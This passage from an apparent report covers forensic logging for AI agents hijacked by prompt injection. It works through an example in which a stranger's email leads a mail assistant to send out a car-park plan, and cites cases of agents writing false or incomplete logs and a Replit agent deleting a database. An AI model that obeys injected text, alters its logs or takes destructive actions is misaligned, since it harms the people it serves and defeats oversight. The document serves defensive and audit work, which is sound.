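- four about the system: its documentation and change logs, its components, its settings, and access to the model itself
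- seven about each tool: its version, what it can do, its instructions, its access requirements, the user data it holds, its state, and its errors

Pustozerova and colleagues published the second list, of 17 elements, in September 2026. Two of them wrote the paper by comparing agents with other AI systems and collecting input from the other 23, who work at universities and at companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Snyk. Each expert contributed on their own specialism and did not necessarily endorse the rest. The list is therefore informed opinion, and the paper describes it as preliminary. Nobody seems to have tested either list on the complete records of a real hijacking.

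Both lists include the conversation, the model's reasoning, the outside information it read, the tools it could use and the tools it did use. This agreement is only modest evidence that the core is right, because the second paper builds on the first. The second list adds four things that matter mainly when there is an attacker:

- **Memory reads and writes**, because an attacker can plant an instruction in one session that takes effect in another.
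- **Delegation**, meaning the chain of people and agents that passed a task along. Without it, an investigator may blame the agent that sent a file when the instruction came from another agent.
- **Trust boundaries**, meaning which sources and components the deployer had decided to trust. A message from a colleague and one from a stranger may look the same in a log.
- **Messages between agents**, because one hijacked agent can pass the injection on to others.

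The last of these is hard to collect when the agents belong to different companies, because each company has only its own part of the trace. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that people also copy agents' text into reports and support tickets, which often removes the details of how an agent produced it.

The second list also has gaps. It omits the model's version, temperature and random seed, which the first list includes and an investigator needs for a replay. Neither list has an entry for the complete context, although both papers call for it in their text.

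### A record for each step

A step here means one model output and whatever the framework does with it. The table combines the two lists into eight fields.

| Field | Question it helps answer | Basis in the two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Context as the model received it | What could have influenced this output? | Spread over several items in both |
| Source and hash of each item in the context | Where did the text come from, and has the original changed since? | The source is in the second list; neither asks for a hash |
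| Model version and settings | Can an investigator replay the decision? | First list |
| Output | What did the model decide to do? | Both |
| Tool call, with arguments and result | What did the agent do, to what, and did it work? | Both |
| Approvals | Could a person have stopped it, and what did they see? | Partly in the second, as the autonomy the agent had in practice |
| Identity used | Whose access rights made the action possible? | Second list |
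| Memory changes | Could the hijacking continue in a later session? | Second list |

A short entry at the start of each session can record what stays the same throughout, such as the available tools, the trust boundaries, the framework version, and the person or agent who started the session. Messages from other agents don't need a separate field, because they enter the context like any other text and the source field can identify the sender.

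Investigators usually lack some of these fields, judging by public records of past incidents. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) tried to reconstruct three public cases, including one in which a Replit agent deleted a database, and scored the result as 57.1% complete. In all three, the records showed who had acted and what the agent did. The inputs and the outcome were only partly recoverable, the reasoning was inaccessible, and the rules and limits that applied to the agent were missing altogether.

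**Sources.** The framework has to save an explicit link between each item in the context and the place it came from. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that link, using 64 saved sessions of agents doing simulated banking tasks. The agents had cited their sources by short labels such as "in-3". The researchers asked Anthropic's model Sonnet which document each agent had cited, but withheld the table that linked labels to documents. In 28 cases the correct answer was that the records did not show which document it was. Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were right. An investigator could not use those correct guesses to prove where an instruction came from. When the researchers supplied the table, anyone could check the same answers.

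**Tool calls.** The framework should record each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Zhao (2026) found in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the seven minimum log fields in a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard on agent authorisation include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the mail assistant sent an email, but not to whom. The framework should also record the call it ran separately from the one the model requested, because a fault or an attacker could change the call in between. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the two separately.

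**Approvals.** A click on "approve" is weak evidence unless the record ties it to a particular action. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the firm's statement is false despite the confirmation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also lists a mismatch between the approved and executed actions among the problems an audit should be able to find. The record should therefore include the recipient, a hash of the attachment and the text that the approver saw. Zhao notes that even this record can't show what the approver understood.

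**Identity.** This field should record the account, the agent and the person or agent it was acting for. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for computer networks that support forensic work, links each access to an identity, a device and the policy that allowed it. However, the paper warns that attributing an action to a human still requires other evidence.

**Reasoning.** Both lists include the model's reasoning, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out. They argue that it varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log it. A framework should save reasoning traces with the output when the provider supplies them, but an investigation should not have to rely on them, because they can omit real causes or include false ones.

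### The mail assistant's record

In the car-park example, the third step was the one that sent the file. Its record might look like this, with hashes shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Session 417, step 3, 09:00:40 |
| Context | 12 items, in order; hash of the whole text 7c1e… |
| Source and hash | Item 7: email from an outside sender, message 88231, fetched 09:00:00, not trusted, hash 5d90… (the other 11 items have similar entries) |
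| Model and settings | Exact model version; temperature 0.7; no seed available |
| Output | A request to send an email; no text for the employee |
| Tool call | Send email; recipient: an outside address; attachment: car-park plan, hash e41b…; result: accepted by the mail server |
| Approvals | None requested; the firm's settings allow sending without approval |
| Identity used | The employee's mail account, used by the assistant for the employee |
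| Memory changes | None |

With this record, an investigator can see that the stranger's email was in the context when the model generated the request to send the file. They can hash the copy in the mailbox to check whether it matches what the model received. They still need a replay to find out which of the 12 items caused the request, and the record lets them rebuild those items. The record of step 2 would show the search for the plan, the first unwanted action.

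Separate fields are also easier to search than free text. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an injection in a simulated log and looked for the one relevant record of a safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, while a search of the structured field returned only the right one. The difference is partly due to their simple text search, but an investigator with thousands of sessions would have a similar problem.

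Much of the record already has standard names. OpenTelemetry's conventions include attributes for the system prompt, the temperature, the seed, the model requested, the model that responded, and a tool's arguments and results. Recording both models helps if a provider silently redirects requests. However, the attributes for model calls and tool calls don't cover approvals, source hashes or memory changes. A framework could add these under its own names, but software from other companies would not recognise them. According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, so later versions may fill some of these gaps.

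The framework cannot capture everything by itself. If the model's provider runs a web search on its own servers, the pages enter the context there, and the framework receives only what the provider sends back. For such tools, the provider would have to return the full text or keep it for the customer.

### Tamper evidence

An attacker who hijacks an agent may also be able to make it change its own log. The framework should therefore send each record to a system the agent has no permission to edit. A separate program, running under a different account, can accept new records and refuse to change or delete old ones.

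A hash chain then makes later changes detectable. The framework, or the separate program, calculates a value for each record from the record itself and the value before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes. Because each value depends on the previous one, h(40) depends on all of the first 40 records. If someone removes the stranger's email from record 2, h(2) and the 38 values after it no longer match.

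The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and to Schneier and Kelsey, who used it to protect log entries written before a break-in.

An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate every value from h(2) onwards, and the new chain would look valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's permissions and logs on another machine, therefore lets the operator copy the latest value to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. If the firm had saved h(40) there, the recalculated chain would end in a value that didn't match it.

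To measure what happens without an outside copy, Bindschaedler and colleagues changed or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the last record because no later value depended on that record. It also could not reveal that somebody was showing two versions of the log to different people.

Their full system solves the two problems separately. It seals the records in batches of 100 and calculates a combined hash for each batch. In the test, this exposed every change and deletion, including those to the last record. It also publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain, which exposed the second version of the log. They estimate that publishing costs $2.30 for 100,000 records on a cheap network. They say a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, so a firm investigating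 its own assistant does not need the blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies are in dispute and have not agreed on who should hold the evidence.

How often the system publishes the latest hash matters more than where it publishes it. In one example, an agent produces one record a second and the system publishes a hash every 100 records. An attacker who takes over the machine can then alter up to 100 seconds of unprotected records. Nothing the machine writes after the takeover is reliable.

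### What a hash chain cannot prove

A hash chain shows whether anyone has changed a record since the system added it, but not whether the record was true or complete at that moment.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the difference with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

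Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model. If a rejected reply had been the first sign that a model was following injected instructions, an investigator would not have known the reply existed.

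Careful reading does little to solve this. Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to tell the altered records from unaltered ones. The best model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37%.

A second log, written independently of the framework, worked much better. The researchers placed a program between the framework and the model to record everything that passed between them, and also recorded each process that started and each file that changed. They then compared the two logs. Anything missing from the framework's log was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or an alteration. This comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations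 and flagged no unaltered record as containing invented text.

None of the 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Their tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so longer sessions may reveal other problems. They also assumed that the organisation running the second log was honest. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that any log an operator runs itself depends on the same assumption. One answer is to compare the log with the model provider's copies, if the provider keeps any. The two matched in all 708 model calls that the researchers checked.

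The firm in the car-park example already has part of a second log, because its mail server records every message that leaves. The firm can check each outgoing message against the assistant's tool calls. If a message from the assistant has no matching call, the assistant's log is incomplete. Zhao recommends this kind of comparison but adds that it cannot reveal an action that bypassed both systems. If the assistant had pasted the plan into a web form, for example, the mail server would have recorded nothing.

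### What it would cost to store

Suppose a session has 40 steps, and the model receives an average of 200 kB of text at each one. Saving the full context at every step takes 40 × 200 kB = 8 MB per session. A deployer with 10,000 sessions a day would need 80 GB of storage a day, or 14.4 TB for 180 days.

Most of this text is repeated, because the framework resends the conversation to the model at each step. In this example, the context might start at 44 kB and grow by 8 kB a step. By the last step it reaches 44 + 39 × 8 = 356 kB and contains everything from the earlier steps. The framework can save each item once and store, for each step, an ordered list of hashes that point to the saved items. If this list and the other fields take 2 kB a step, the whole session needs 356 + 40 × 2 = 436 kB.

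Many sessions also share the same system prompt and tool definitions. If these make up 40 kB of the first context, storing one copy for all sessions reduces the total to 396 kB.

| Method | One session | One day | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context at every step | 8 MB | 80 GB | 14.4 TB |
| Each item once per session | 0.44 MB | 4.4 GB | 0.78 TB |
| Shared instructions once for all sessions as well | 0.40 MB | 4.0 GB | 0.71 TB |

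The second method needs about one-eighteenth of the space. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the full 180-day archive would cost $288 a month with the first method and about $16 with the second. The saving is smaller if the framework summarizes parts of the conversation, since it must then keep both the summary and the original text.

Dai and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. Their second log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, rather than the 1.08 times it needed, because two of the products rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers saved each version. For production systems that handle a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only references in the trace. This also lets a company show engineers the trace without letting them read the messages.

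The hash chain adds very little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of about 48 microseconds per record for their complete system, or about 2 milliseconds for a 40-step session. Their figures come mainly from simulated sessions, but a call to a language model usually takes far longer than either delay.

### Privacy and secrets

The money matters less than the content of the archive, which would include every private message that the mail assistant had read.

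One way to reduce the risk is to keep only a hash of some items. In its advice on AI incidents, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests this, along with removing personal data, for organisations that consider full prompts too sensitive to store. An investigator can hash an email that is still in the mailbox and compare the two hashes. If a web page has changed, however, the hash shows only that the text is different, not what it used to say. A sensible compromise is to save the full text of public web pages, which disappear easily and are rarely private, and to save only hashes of messages and documents that the firm already stores elsewhere. The firm would then have to make sure that neither a user nor the agent could permanently delete those originals during the retention period.

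The framework can also encrypt the text and delete it on schedule without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes and decisions but not the encrypted text itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the text, keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new entry that records the erasure. Anyone can still verify that the decision took place. An attacker can still recover something short, such as a phone number, from its hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash, and destroying the key along with the text, prevents this. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether such erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

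Their design also gives each record its own encryption key, so a company can hand an auditor three records out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This suits a dispute over a known action but is less helpful at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows which message contained the injection and somebody has to read them all. Ezell and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a company keeps and what it reports. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, and the company would share the full versions only if an investigator asked for them.

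Passwords and access tokens need stricter treatment. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens in their list because they help trace who did what, but anyone who stole a log of working tokens could use them. The record can instead hold a hash of the token, the account it belongs to and the permissions it carried. If a tool returns a password in a web page or file, the framework should replace it with a marker before saving the text and note where it did so. The replay will then differ slightly from the original session, but protecting the password justifies the difference.

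The archive also contains working injections, which could hijack an agent that reads it. A firm that uses AI to search its archive should make sure the AI can't send messages or change files.

### How long to keep it

A single retention period is either too long for private messages or too short for slow attacks, which can outlast the six-month legal minimum. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that companies extend when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases. The tiers below follow that suggestion, but the exact periods are a matter of judgement.

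| What to keep | Suggested period |
|---|---|
| Full records of sessions in which the agent could only read | 30 days, or longer if the law requires it |
| Full records of sessions in which the agent could send, pay, delete or publish | Six months |
| Each memory change, with the full record of the step that made it | As long as the memory entry exists, plus six months |
| Sources, hashes, tool names, recipients, approvals and identities for every step, without the text | Two years |
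| Everything from a session under investigation | Until the case is closed |

The third tier handles slow attacks by keeping the record of the step that planted an instruction in the agent's memory for as long as the instruction remains there. The framework must link each memory entry to the step that created it, and should copy that link whenever the agent edits or merges its notes.

The fourth tier takes little storage. At 2 kB a step, the 10,000 daily sessions in the earlier example would produce 0.8 GB a day, or 584 GB over two years. If a firm discovered a hijacking after a year, it could use these records to find every other session that had read an item with the same hash. The search would miss emails in which the attacker had changed even one word, though the recipient's address might still connect the cases.

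Recipients and account names are personal data too, and two years is a long time to keep them. A firm with a low-risk assistant might reasonably choose one year.

### The burden on small developers

It makes far more sense for framework developers to include such a system than for every deployer to build one separately. The amount of code is modest. Dai and colleagues built their second log from about 230 lines of standard components, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, which does more, has about 1,500 lines. Running the system is more work, because someone has to manage the keys, control who can read the archive and check that records are still arriving.

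A volunteer who maintains an open-source framework does not need to take on that work. The framework can write the eight fields to storage that the deployer chooses, so the volunteer never has to receive anyone's data. A firm with ten employees could begin by saving the context with its sources, saving tool calls with their arguments, and sending a copy to an account that the agent cannot edit. A reasonable next step is the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's list, which adds configuration changes such as a new plugin or wider permissions. These changes may explain why an email that was harmless in March hijacked the agent in April.

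Regulators could also base requirements on what an agent can do instead of on company size. A two-person company whose agent makes bank transfers can cause more harm than a large company whose agent only summarises documents, so exempting companies by size alone would leave out some of the cases that most need a record.

### Testing whether the record is good enough

A framework can have all eight fields and still produce a useless record. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, notes that the evidence available to a later reader depends on what the vendor's software produces, how the operator set it up, how other software converted it, and which files still exist. A deployer can test all of these at once with a drill:

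1. A tester runs ten sessions on a test account with invented files. Five contain a harmless injection, such as an instruction to forward a dummy document, and five contain none.
2. The firm waits a month, so that anything with a short retention period has time to disappear.
3. The tester deletes a record from a copy of one session and changes a record in a copy of another, to find out whether the integrity checks catch it.
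4. Someone who took no part in the sessions receives the records of all ten, including the two altered copies in place of their originals. This person has no access to the agent, the mailbox or the staff.
5. For each session, the outsider answers one question for each of the eight fields and names the entry that supports each answer. They also say whether there was a hijacking and, if so, which text probably caused it.

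The outsider should be someone who does not already know how the agent works, because people who do can fill gaps in its log without noticing. Bindschaedler and colleagues found every planted problem in their own tests, but they acknowledge that they wrote the questions themselves and used no independent investigators.

The scoring should separate supported answers from lucky guesses, as Yun and colleagues did. When the record lacks the information, the right answer is to say so. Suppose the outsider responds to 80 questions about the eight fields with 50 correct answers that the record supports, 18 correct guesses and 4 wrong answers. For the remaining 8, they say that the record does not contain the answer. A firm that counted only correct answers would get a score of 68 out of 80, or 85%, but the record supported just 50 answers, or 63%. The firm can use the other 30 to find which fields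 to fix.

As a final check, the outsider rebuilds the context of the first unwanted step from the saved items and hashes it. If the hash matches the one in the record, the outsider has the exact text the framework logged and can use it for a replay. Otherwise, something is missing or altered, and the firm can look for the cause while the people who staged the session still remember what the agent read.
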